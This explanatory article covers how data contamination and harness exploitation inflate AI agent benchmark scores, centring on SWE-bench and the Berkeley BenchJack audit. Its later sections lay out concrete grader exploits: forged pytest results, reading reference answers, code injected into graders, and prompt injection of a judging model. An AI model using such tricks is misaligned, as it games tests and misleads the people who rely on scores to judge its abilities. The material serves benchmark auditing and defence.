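# Harness exploitation and data contamination: two ways an AI agent's benchmark score can mislead

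## How an agent's run becomes a leaderboard score

Data contamination and harness exploitation can both make an AI agent's benchmark score overstate what the agent can do. An AI agent is a language model with tools, which it uses to work through a task in many steps, running commands and reacting to the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with an automatic check at the end, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks the agent passes. Data contamination means that a model saw a benchmark's tasks or answers during training, so its score partly reflects memory. Harness exploitation means getting credit during a run through a weakness in the evaluation set-up instead of by doing the intended work. Researchers have worried about contamination for years. Exploitation became more widely known in April 2026, when a team at UC Berkeley got near-perfect scores on most of eight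 well-known agent benchmarks without solving a single task, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026).

People act on these scores. According to Buntz, companies quote them in press releases, investors use them to justify valuations, and engineers use them to choose a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, includes tracking how well models do software engineering on their own, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Hamin and Edelman wrote *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models itself and uses the results to follow trends and inform decisions about real-world use.

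### One task, from bug report to percentage

The best-known agent benchmark is SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from the public history of 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and discarded any that didn't make at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them for unfair tests and vague descriptions, and published 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies went on to quote scores on this version when they released new models.

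One of the 500 tasks comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's username check accepted names with a line break at the end because it used a text pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The human fix changed two places in one file, replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. This fix is the task's reference solution, called the gold patch. The tests from the same pull request form a separate file, the test patch.

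The agent receives the text of the bug report and a copy of Django as it stood just before the fix. It sees neither the gold patch nor the new tests. It works in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment whose details vary between evaluators. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a bare Linux container without network access. The evaluators have deleted all version history later than the issue, because it contains the human solution. In this set-up, the model has a command line and two tools for editing files. It takes one action, sees the output and takes the next. On the username bug, the agent might search for the check, open the file, try a name with a line break, change the pattern and try the name again. The complete record of what the agent did and saw during a run is its trace, which some sources call a transcript or a trajectory.

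What the agent hands in is a patch, a piece of text listing which lines to remove and which to add. Under SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, a submission has just three fields: the task's identifier, the model's name and the patch. Grading then runs as follows, in the procedure that Jimenez and colleagues set out:

1. The software restores the project to its state before the human fix and installs what the project needs to run.
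2. It adds the test patch.
3. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch does not fit the code, the software tries to repair its formatting, and a patch that still does not fit scores zero.
4. It runs the tests and saves what they print.
5. It reads that printed log, works out which tests passed and compares the result with two lists.

One list holds the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. For the username bug, this list would include a test that submits a name with a trailing line break and checks that it is rejected. The other list holds regression tests, which passed both before and after the fix and show whether the agent has broken something else. The median task has one test on the first list and 51 on the second. The agent resolves the task only if every test on both lists passes, with no partial credit, and a test missing from the log counts as a failure.

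This procedure bases its verdict entirely on what the tests print. It doesn't compare the agent's patch with the gold patch, which is sensible because a bug can have many good fixes, and it doesn't check the trace.

The leaderboard score is the percentage of tasks resolved, so each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified is worth 0.2 percentage points. As of September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 first at 97.0%, or 485 tasks. In 2023 the best model resolved 1.96% of the full benchmark's 2,294 tasks, though it had no sandbox to work in and wrote each patch from files that a search program had picked out. Vals AI no longer tests new models on SWE-bench Verified because scores have bunched near the top. The number of tasks also needs checking, because it varies between evaluators. Epoch AI grades on 484 tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines,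 and it notes that OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5.

### Model, scaffold, harness and grader

Four pieces of software took part in that run.

| Part | What it does | In the SWE-bench example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces text, including the commands to run | Claude Opus 5 |
| Scaffold | Gives the model tools and a working loop | mini-SWE-agent, which offers a command line and nothing else |
| Evaluation harness | Sets up the task, runs the agent, grades the result and records the score | The software that prepares the container, applies the patch and runs the tests |
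| Grader | The part of the harness that decides pass or fail | The tests, and the script that reads their output |

The word "harness" can be confusing because it is commonly used for two of these. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an "evaluation harness", which runs tests from end to end, from an "agent harness", also called a scaffold, which lets a model act as an agent. *Harness Engineering* (2026) makes the same distinction, explaining that the SWE-bench harness wraps an agent to test it, while an agent harness wraps a model to make it act. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces both senses to the older "test harness" of software engineering. Many authors write "harness" without saying which sense they mean. The command that starts SWE-bench's grading uses the word in the evaluation sense, whereas the "Harness" column on the Vals AI leaderboard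 lists scaffolds. The safest convention is to use "scaffold" for the layer around the model and "harness" only for the evaluation software, which is what harness exploitation concerns.

The scaffold still matters for reading a score, because the score reflects the model and the scaffold together. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which uses "harness" to mean the scaffold, collects cases in which evaluators kept the model and changed only the scaffold. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. That 9.5-point gap is about twice the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in the standard scaffold. Zhang and colleagues argue from this and other evidence that the scaffold often affects the score more than the choice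 among comparable models does.

That comparison sets a whole field of models against a single model in two scaffolds, so it isn't enough to support the general claim. Models also don't always score higher in their own developer's scaffold. On Vals AI's leaderboard, GPT 5.5 scored 82.6% in the minimal mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 4.8 also did slightly better in the minimal scaffold than in Claude Code. Two scores can be used to compare models only if the scaffold was the same, which is why the SWE-bench team keeps a separate ranking in which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent. Raising a score with a better scaffold isn't cheating, because a scaffold that helps a model find the right file makes a better agent.

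### Acting instead of answering

Older benchmarks needed much simpler evaluators. In a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, the model reads a question and gives an answer, and a script compares the answer with the key. The model's training data may have included the key, so contamination is a danger here too. But during the test the model can only produce text, so it can't open the answer file or edit the script.

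An agent can read files, write and run code, change settings, install software and, unless someone has cut the connection, search the internet. It needs these abilities to do the work, but they also make the test harder to control. NIST, the US standards institute that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, observes that the ability to run code gives an agent many new openings for unintended solutions. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the whole route from task to score as something to check, including what the agent can inspect, which tools it can call, what it can alter, what feedback it gets and how its behaviour is turned into a number. Even with good questions and a sensible metric, the score can mislead if the test environment offers a shortcut.

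Grading changes too, because an agent's result is unstructured, as *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out. The result might be a set of file edits or a changed database, so the grader has to examine the state of the environment the agent worked in. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the proper check is whether the database contains a reservation. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks in a web browser, checks pages and the data behind them. OSWorld, which has agents operate a desktop computer, uses scripts that inspect files, settings and databases after the agent has finished. This is a better test than relying on the agent's own report, but the grader's evidence comes from a place where the agent has just been working. The same is true of SWE-bench, whose tests run on code that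 includes the agent's patch.

### What a score is supposed to show

A score has validity if it supports the claim about capability that people draw from it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, breaks the reasoning into four parts: a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric and a claim. For SWE-bench, the phenomenon is skill at repairing real software, the task is a bug report with its code, and the metric is the percentage resolved. The claim is roughly that an agent scoring 80% would fix about four in five comparable bugs in comparable projects, including bugs that nobody has fixed yet. A buyer is paying for fixes to those unfixed bugs, not for another fix to the username problem that Django's maintainers solved long ago.

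Benchmark designers often don't explain why a score supports the claim based on it. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered evidence for the validity of their benchmark, and that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Broad claims are especially hard to support. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings agreed about as well between benchmarks for different abilities as between benchmarks for the same one. A high score on a "reasoning" benchmark may therefore show little about reasoning in particular. A narrower claim, such as that an agent can fix bugs in Python projects like those in the benchmark, is much easier to defend.

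Zhu and colleagues split the validity of agent benchmarks into two conditions. Outcome validity requires that a positive result from the grader means the agent succeeded at the task. Task validity requires that an agent can succeed if, and only if, it has the ability being tested. Both can fail in ways that make an agent look worse than it is. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

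Contamination and exploitation err in the opposite direction, but at different points. A model that remembers Django's fix can submit a patch that repairs the username check. The patch should pass the tests, and the error comes later, when someone infers that the model would have found the fix unaided or could repair the next bug. In a run that exploits the harness, the bug may still be there when the run is logged as a success. Both can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. In NIST's view, the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's own intent.

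## Data contamination: how test answers get into a model

Language models learn from large amounts of text and code, much of it copied from the public internet. SWE-bench's tasks also come from the public internet, so a model's training data can easily include them.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, define two kinds of contamination. Exact contamination means that a benchmark item also appears in the training data. Syntactic contamination means that the training data contain a reworded version of the item, for example with different punctuation or a few synonyms. Researchers disagree about whether reworded items should count, because it is hard to tell whether a model is recalling such an item or reasoning about it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow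 Generalization*, also count "semantic duplicates", training items that look different but convey the same solution. For example, one test exercise is to write a Python function that flattens a nested list, and the training data they searched contained a differently written function that does the same thing.

Even that is too narrow for agent benchmarks. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) also counts cases as contamination when a model trained on some form of the solution without seeing the test item itself. For example, a model tested on whether Amazon reviews are positive may have trained on the star ratings that Amazon's website shows next to them. SWE-bench has this problem throughout, because the fixes, the tests and much of the discussion were public before Jimenez and colleagues turned them into tasks.

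### From a memorised patch to a familiar project

Contamination varies in degree, and at one extreme the model has memorised the answer. When OpenAI tested several models for recall, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both changed lines of Django's username fix given only the task's identifier.

Contamination is harder to notice when a model knows only part of the answer. In the `get_annotation` task, a model that happens to know the function's unstated name still has to write the code, but its fix can pass where an equally good one fails. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) grade such partial knowledge. Experts revealed each bug report to a model bit by bit, without any code, and noted whatever the model produced that wasn't in the prompt. The lowest grade is recalling the name of an affected file or function, followed by the logic of the repair, and then actual lines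 from the patch or the tests.

General familiarity covers a whole codebase rather than any particular task. A model trained on a lot of Django code can locate the form code, describe what the main classes do and predict how the maintainers would name things.

Memorised answers and task-specific fragments clearly distort a score meant to predict how an agent will handle unfixed bugs. OpenAI compares them to sharing an exam's problems and solutions with students beforehand. Even students who don't memorise the answers will do better than those who never saw them. Familiarity is harder to judge. An engineer who has spent years on Django fixes Django bugs faster, and nobody calls that cheating. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) criticises the benchmark but also grants that models "legitimately learn coding patterns during training".

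Liang and colleagues worry that models' familiarity with SWE-bench's projects doesn't carry over to others. They gave ten models a bug report and the project's name, with no code, and asked which file needed changing. The best model named a correct file for 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. For tasks from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and pandas, the best result was 53%. They conclude that models have overfitted to SWE-bench's twelve projects, in addition to memorising individual tasks. The comparison is imperfect because a file in NumPy may be harder to guess than one in Django, but the gap is large.

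Chen, Yang and colleagues tested for familiarity more directly by disguising the projects. Their software renames files, classes and functions, so `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It also rewords the bug report and rearranges and rewrites code near the bug without changing what it does. Pass rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models.

Strange names might slow an agent down even on tasks it had never seen. To check this, they ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model, and its pass rate was 17.27% with or without the disguise. That is only 19 tasks passed, and a drop in proportion to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been just four or five tasks, so the unchanged rate is weak evidence on its own. The number of actions is stronger evidence. The disguise made the agent take 76% more actions on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% more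 on the new tasks, which suggests that most of the extra work on SWE-bench Verified came from losing familiar names.

Whether familiarity is a problem therefore depends on what the score is used to show. If it is used to show that an agent can fix bugs in Django, familiarity with Django is part of the skill. That familiarity is much less useful to a company that wants an agent for its own private code, and Epoch AI cautions that SWE-bench Verified might not generalise well to closed-source code. The score is too high for that company's purposes even if the model has never seen any of the answers.

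### Routes into the training data

Test answers get into a model most directly through public code. Developers of language models collect public repositories in bulk, and Liang and colleagues note that GitHub code is a prominent part of the training data of LLaMA, PaLM and Codex. Any recent copy of Django contains the repaired username check, and the project's version history contains the exact change and its tests. A model trained on either can learn the fix even if its developers have never downloaded a benchmark file.

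Discussion of the code is public too. People debate a bug in an issue thread, mailing lists carry copies of the thread, and users ask about the problem on help sites. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026), which tested models on questions about whole software projects, found that some responses were near-verbatim copies of accepted answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Release notes for a new version describe the change and may name the new function or option in a single sentence. That sentence can be enough for a model to pass a test that requires the exact name.

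Once a benchmark exists, its contents start to spread. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched web text for exact wording from 24 benchmarks and found leaked items. Some had originally come from the web, other benchmarks and online quizzes had reused some, and blogs and papers had quoted others as examples. Only one of 500 SWE-bench tasks turned up nearly complete in a web crawl from January 2025, but the search would have missed a paraphrase of the bug report or a copy of the repaired code. Testing can also leak a benchmark. Jacovi and colleagues note that anyone who sends test items to a company's model over the internet gives the company a copy, which it may use for training unless it has promised not to.

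Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. If one model writes out a solution from memory, a second model trained on that output can learn the solution without seeing the original. Jacovi and colleagues therefore treat a model as contaminated if any model it learned from was contaminated. Agents produce a lot of such text. *TensorBench* (2026), a coding benchmark, warns that traces, tests and successful patches can enter later training data.

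The last route is post-training, when developers refine a model on selected tasks, often by rewarding correct answers. Spiesberger and colleagues examined Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. Its reward-based training data contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reported results. In the training data they searched, Spiesberger and colleagues also found semantic duplicates of about 76% of the problems in a programming-competition benchmark and of every exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python problems. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

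The MBPP result isn't very worrying, since flattening a list is a common exercise for people learning Python. The training experiments are more worrying. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that 4 in 10,000 training items are semantic duplicates, then trained models on reworded items from a reasoning benchmark at that rate. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points on other items from the same benchmark, which had no duplicates in the added data. Training on material very close to a test can evidently raise the score even when that material doesn't contain the answers to the scored questions.

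### Accidents, cheating and the history of the concern

The ZebraLogic overlap was an error, and the Olmo team has since fixed it. *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (2024) describes the usual practice as "honest-but-negligent" training and separates it from malicious contamination, in which a developer deliberately trains on test items to top a leaderboard. The difference matters for assigning blame and choosing a defence. A marker string in a benchmark's files helps honest developers filter out the test items, but it won't stop someone who wants to train on them. The difference matters much less to someone reading the score, because the inflation can be the same either way. Outsiders can seldom tell whether contamination happened, let alone whether it was deliberate. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, cites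 an October 2024 count in which only 9 of 30 prominent models came with information about overlap between training and test data.

Data contamination was a concern before AI agents. Keeping training and test data apart is a basic rule of machine learning, but it became hard to follow once developers began training on web crawls. The teams behind GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020 searched for word sequences that appeared in both training and test data. According to Jacovi and colleagues, OpenAI had by 2023 found BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, too compromised to use. Roig recounts a well-known warning from that period by Narayanan and Kapoor, who found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added to the programming site Codeforces before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later.

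### What memory does in a long task

A Codeforces problem has everything the solver needs on one page, but a SWE-bench Verified task comes with about 760 Python files on average, and the agent has to find the right one before it can repair anything. A model that remembers the repository from its training data can find that file with less searching.

Chen, Yang and colleagues followed an agent as it worked on a Django bug in which the framework overwrote a programmer's method. With the original names, the agent searched for the familiar method pattern in a likely folder, opened the right file and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised version, it listed directories, read tests and configuration files, and built a small reproduction of the problem before settling on the location. It submitted the same patch after 217 actions. The limit was 250, so a somewhat harder bug could have used all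 of them. For the two models whose extra actions they broke down, more than 80% of those actions were exploration, and the rest were editing and testing.

A model can also remember requirements that the instructions leave out, as OpenAI's example of task django-14725 shows. In Django, a model formset is a group of forms on one page for editing several database records at once. In *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation*, Graham reported that developers had no reliable way to offer an "edit only" page. They tried setting the number of blank extra forms to zero, but a visitor could still send additional data and create new records. The report didn't name a solution.

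The eventual fix added a parameter called `edit_only`, and the task's hidden tests use it. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named parameter fails, because Python raises an error when a call includes an argument that the function doesn't define. An agent could realistically choose another name. After the change went in, a commenter on Graham's report suggested `can_add` instead, which would have matched other options in Django's code.

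GPT-5.2's pass was one of 31 on tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve. In its reasoning, it mentioned an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", inferred that the sandbox code might predate the parameter, and decided to implement it because hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

The model's reasoning is good evidence that it remembered the `edit_only` parameter, because it mentions version 4.1, which isn't in the report and which a guess wouldn't have supplied. It doesn't prove that the model would have failed without that memory. The report contains the words "edit only", which make the parameter's name easy to guess, so an agent with no memory of the change might also have found it.

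OpenAI traces the memory to Django's release notes, and the notes for version 4.1 (2022) do announce the new argument in one sentence. The argument's name had also appeared in *GSoC Task 6* (2019), a blog post about an earlier attempt at the feature. Comments under Graham's report used the name repeatedly, and Django's public mailing list carried copies of those comments. Removing every SWE-bench file from the training data would have left all of these sources in.

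Removing this knowledge from a model would also make little sense, since anyone who builds websites with Django today ought to know about `edit_only`. It is a leaked answer only because the task uses a version of the code from before the parameter existed.

### Why a clean run doesn't help

Contamination happens during training, before an agent starts work in the sandbox. The knowledge is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so changing the sandbox can't remove it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired edition of SWE-bench Pro, uses a locked set-up and grades every patch in a clean container. The paper notes among its limitations that these measures stop agents from looking up answers during the test but don't stop memorisation during training, because the public fixes are older than the models.

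The trace may not reveal contamination either. An agent that had memorized the username fix would open the right file, change two patterns and run the tests, and so would an agent that worked out the fix from its knowledge of Django. GPT-5.2 happened to write out what it recalled, but another model could have used the same fact without mentioning it.

This can happen even when the grader has no flaw. A memorised patch also passes reasonable tests, such as those for the username bug, though memory helps more when a test requires `edit_only`.

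How much a model remembers also depends on the model. A model can't have memorised a fix that appeared after its training data ended, which is why some evaluators prefer fresh or private tasks. Even models released within about a year of each other can differ widely. Liang and colleagues gave eight models the lines of code just before each fix in SWE-bench Verified and asked them to continue. OpenAI's o3-mini reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% of tasks, and Claude 4 Opus did so in 31.6%. Some of those matches are probably short fixes that any good programmer would write the same way. Still, memorisation can give two equally skilled models different scores on the same benchmark, and subtracting the same number of points from every model's score wouldn't correct for it.

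## Harness exploitation: how a run can score without solving the task

Harness exploitation does not depend on training, because the agent gets its credit during the run through a weakness in the evaluation set-up. The weakness might be a test report that the agent can edit, an answer file that it can open, or a grader that accepts almost any reply. Harness exploitation is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Reward hacking also occurs during training, when there may be no benchmark.

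An agent can also benefit from a bad grader without trying to. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes a WebArena task in which the agent had to work out how long a route takes. The agent answered "45 + 8 minutes" and the grader marked this correct, although the right answer was 63 minutes. Nothing suggests that the agent was trying to fool the grader, but this was still an unearned pass, meaning a pass for a run that didn't show the ability the task tests. Someone who deliberately exploits a harness tries to collect as many unearned passes as possible.

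### The agent that did nothing

A forerunner of the 2026 Berkeley work appeared in July 2025, when Zhu and colleagues turned their two conditions, outcome validity and task validity, into a 43-question list called the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They drew it partly from a study of 17 widely used agent benchmarks, then reviewed ten of them by hand. Seven of the ten had flaws in outcome validity, and seven had flaws in task validity. They also ran experiments to measure how much each problem they found changed the score.

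One well-known case is τ-bench, in which an agent plays a customer-service representative. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader counts these tasks as successes if the booking database is unchanged at the end. An agent that returns nothing therefore passes all of them without reading the airline's rules. It scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A few other tasks only require the reply to contain certain text from the database, so an agent that copies the whole database into its reply passes those too.

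SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP archive that the agent could access. Reading the files required the password, but listing their names and overwriting them did not. An agent could therefore replace each test with one that always passes and score 100% without finishing any of the jobs.

Many of the other problems did not involve exploitation. OSWorld's grader looked for page elements that real websites had since removed, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section and lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. KernelBench, where the task is to write fast programs for graphics chips, tested each program on inputs of only one shape. It passed programs that fail on other shapes, which overstated the rate of correct programs by about 31 points. The seven-in-ten figures count benchmarks with validity problems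 of any kind, so they are a poor guide to how many benchmarks an agent could cheat.

### Eight benchmarks in April, ten in May

For the April 2026 study, the UC Berkeley team, led by PhD student Hao Wang, built an agent to collect credit without solving tasks and ran it on eight benchmarks. Buntz reports that it scored 100% on five and roughly 100% on WebArena (he rounds this up to six in his headline). It also scored about 98% on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, and 73% on OSWorld.

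In May the team published *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes BenchJack, a tool that audits benchmarks automatically, and reports its results on ten of them. Five had been in the April study and five were new. The paper left out GAIA, FieldWorkArena and CAR-bench, which the April study had covered.

| Benchmark | What it tests | April study | May paper: tasks exploited |
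|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing Python projects | 100% | 500 of 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Harder software repairs in several languages | 100% | 731 of 731 |
| Terminal-Bench | Work at a command line | 100% | 241 of 241 |
| WebArena | Using websites | About 100% | 812 of 812 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 73% | 369 of 369 |
| FieldWorkArena | Field-work tasks | 100% | Not included |
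| CAR-bench | Acting as an assistant under set policies | 100% | Not included |
| GAIA | General assistance | About 98% | Not included |
| FrontierSWE | Very long programming tasks | Not included | 17 of 17 |
| NetArena | Managing computer networks | Not included | 5,000 of 5,030 |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | Not included | 74 of 75 |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | Not included | 79 of 88 |
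| AgentBench | A mixture of task types | Not included | 300 of 903 |

Wang and colleagues describe nine of the ten May results as near-perfect. SkillsBench, at 89.8%, barely fits that description, but its nine misses came from container faults, not from any defence in the benchmark. The exception is AgentBench, where the exploit passed all 300 standard database tasks but none of the tasks of the other four types. The number of Terminal-Bench tasks is unclear, because the paper gives 89 where it introduces the benchmarks and 241 where it reports the exploit. The exploit worked on every task it was run on, so the success rate is the same either way.

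### From source code to a working exploit

BenchJack gives a coding agent the benchmark's source code and takes the agent through three stages. The published results used Anthropic's Claude Code as the agent.

The agent begins by mapping the harness. It finds the command that starts an evaluation, the scoring code, the files that define the tasks and the environment in which a competing agent would work, and it lists every task by its identifier. The most important parts of the map are the trust boundaries, where something the competing agent controls reaches the grader, such as the log of test results in SWE-bench.

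The agent then scans for eight classes of flaw. It must mark each one as present, absent or uncertain, and cite the file and line. It records its findings in a ledger, with a severity rating and the affected tasks for each flaw. Ordinary code-scanning programs can help, for example by finding every place where a grader runs text as code, but they're much less useful for finding errors in the scoring logic.

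In the last stage, the agent writes an exploit, a script that runs the benchmark and tries to get the highest score without doing any of the tasks. A second pass rereads the script, corrects anything that breaks the rules and records only the tasks that the exploit passed. This stage makes the results convincing because anyone can see from the score whether a suspected flaw matters, which is hard to judge from a description.

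BenchJack's hack rates (the share of tasks that an exploit passes) have stronger support than its flaw count. It reported 219 distinct flaws across the ten benchmarks, but that count comes from the ledger, where the tool labels each finding as detected but not yet verified. An exploit needs only a few flaws to work, so many of the 219 remain untested.

BenchJack's rules exclude fraud by the operator, because anyone who runs a benchmark on their own computer could type 100% into the results file, and that would show nothing about the benchmark. The exploit must start the benchmark through its official entry point and use the default scaffold, or a minimal one if there is no working default. It can't alter the harness beforehand, rely on the operator to make a mistake, or use memorised answers. It can use only information that a model could see during a run and actions that a model could take.

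When a benchmark comes with a working scaffold, BenchJack replaces the language model with a small program that returns prepared replies, such as the same patch for every bug. This cleanly separates exploitation from contamination, because the program has no training data and so can't have memorised anything.

### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues derived the eight classes from earlier reports of reward hacking. The classes are easiest to understand by asking what the grader relied on and who produced it.

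Isolation failure means that the agent and the grader share an environment, so changes the agent makes there can affect the grading. In SWE-bench Verified, the harness applies the agent's patch and runs the tests in the same container. It restores the test files to their proper state but leaves any new files the patch adds. Many Python projects run their tests with pytest, which automatically loads a configuration file with the right name. The exploit's patch adds a nine-line file of this kind that changes each test's result to "passed" before pytest reports it. The grader takes the results from the log, so it counts the tests as passed even though the patch fixes none of the bugs.

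Other benchmarks store the answers where the agent can read them. WebArena keeps a configuration file for each task, including the reference answer, on the machine where the agent's browser runs. The browser can open local files, so the agent can read the answer and submit it. The grader accepts the answer because it is correct, but the designers were wrong to treat a correct answer as a sign that the agent used the website.

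The third class, remote code execution, is more drastic. In AgentBench's database tasks, the agent submits its answer as text, and the grader runs that text as Python code if it has the form of a list. An agent can submit code that replaces the grader's comparison function with one that always reports a match, so that the current task and every later database task pass.

An agent can also exploit a grader that is a language model. Some harnesses paste the agent's output into the judging model's prompt without marking where the instructions end and the output begins. In CAR-bench, one of the April benchmarks, an agent can add a hidden comment, worded like a note from the evaluators, saying that the assistant followed every policy. The judging model may then treat the comment as guidance from the evaluators. This technique, called prompt injection, is less dependable than running code because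 a different judging model might ignore the comment.

Weak string matching is a much simpler problem. For many WebArena tasks, the grader only checks whether the right answer appears somewhere in the agent's reply. A single prepared reply containing every number from 0 to 999, plus "yes" and "no", will pass any of these tasks whose answer is on that list. Zhu and colleagues had already noted in 2025 that WebArena's grader ignores irrelevant extra text.

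FieldWorkArena, another of the April benchmarks, has what the paper calls an evaluation logic gap. Its validation function awards full marks if the last message in the conversation came from the assistant, regardless of what the message says. The do-nothing agent on τ-bench scored 38% in much the same way, by passing a check that doesn't require an agent to attempt the task.

The seventh class is trusting the output of untrusted code. In FrontierSWE, after the agent finishes, a script calculates the score and writes it to a file that the harness reads. But the agent works in the same sandbox and can write to the same folder, so it can put a maximum score there in advance. If the script stops early because of an error, the harness reads the agent's number. The exploit also replaces the Python program that runs the script with one that writes the same maximum score, so it works even when no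 error would have stopped the script.

Excessive permissions, the last class, seldom make a benchmark exploitable on their own. AgentBench runs its database tasks in a container with full administrator rights and a connection to Docker, the software that controls containers on the host machine, though the tasks need neither. These permissions don't earn points directly, but an agent that already had its code running in the grader could use them to take over the host, although Wang and colleagues' exploit only changed scores.

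The classes overlap a good deal. The paper uses the SWE-bench Verified exploit to illustrate isolation failure, but lists trusted output as that benchmark's major flaw. Both descriptions are fair, since the agent can forge the log only because its code runs alongside the tests. The classes are a useful list of places to look for flaws, but the exact number of flaws in each means little.

### Why one flaw can expose every task

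Most of the 219 flaws affect either a single task or all the tasks in a benchmark, because harnesses are part task-specific and part shared. Each task has its own material, such as a bug report, a reference answer or a particular check, but the container set-up, the program that runs the tests and the code that reads the results are usually common to the whole benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, an error in one task's check can raise a score by at most 0.2 percentage points, while an error in how the harness collects test results can raise it by up to 100, because an agent can exploit it with the same patch on all 500 tasks.

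Reachable answers, code execution, logic gaps and trusted output made up most of the findings, but the exploits relied mainly on isolation failures and trusted output. Isolation failures were less common, but they tended to affect every task at once, and exploiting them required no thought about any particular task. Code-execution flaws were often severe but usually needed separate work for each case. Prompt injection and excessive permissions weren't the major flaw in any of the ten benchmarks.

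Many Terminal-Bench tasks share a weak point. After the agent finishes, the harness runs a test script in the agent's container, and that script uses a standard download program to install its testing tool. The exploit replaces the download program with a fake one that installs a fake testing tool, which then reports success. The same exploit works whether the task is about data recovery or cryptography. SWE-bench Pro took slightly more work because its projects use several programming languages. The exploit has separate versions for Python, Go and JavaScript, which were enough for all 731 tasks.

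A flaw in one task can also compromise the scores of other tasks. To check one OSWorld task, the grader reads the list of favourite desktop applications from the agent's virtual machine and runs the text as Python code on the grading computer. An agent that puts code in that list can take control of the grader and overwrite the scores of all the remaining tasks. On about 300 tasks, the exploit could also fake the file or setting that the grader inspects, and on 30 tasks that OSWorld's designers had made impossible, it only had to declare failure. Having several methods may explain why the OSWorld score rose from 73% in April to 100% in May.

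AgentBench resisted the exploit better partly because its task types don't all use the same scoring code. Taking over the grader for the database tasks didn't raise scores on the other four types. This partial protection seems to be a side effect of combining several different tests in one benchmark rather than a security measure.

According to Buntz, the Berkeley team thinks the underlying problem is a failure of isolation, which goes deeper than bugs in scoring code. Wang told him that older software development methods had an explicit system design stage, and that many agent benchmarks "ignore those stages entirely". The May results support Wang's view. If the problem were mostly carelessly written tasks, an exploit would gain points only one task at a time, and a near-perfect score would take hundreds of separate exploits.

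### What a working exploit proves

A working exploit proves that a run can earn credit without solving the task, but not that any model on the leaderboard has done so. Wang and colleagues call their auditing method "clairvoyant" because BenchJack reads the benchmark's source code, looks for known kinds of flaw and can revise its exploit until it works. A competing agent normally gets a task description and a sandbox. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown leading models using these exploits in normal evaluation runs, and that models might find some of them hard to create. They do cite cases of models gaming graders without being told to, but establishing how often this happens requires evidence from real runs.

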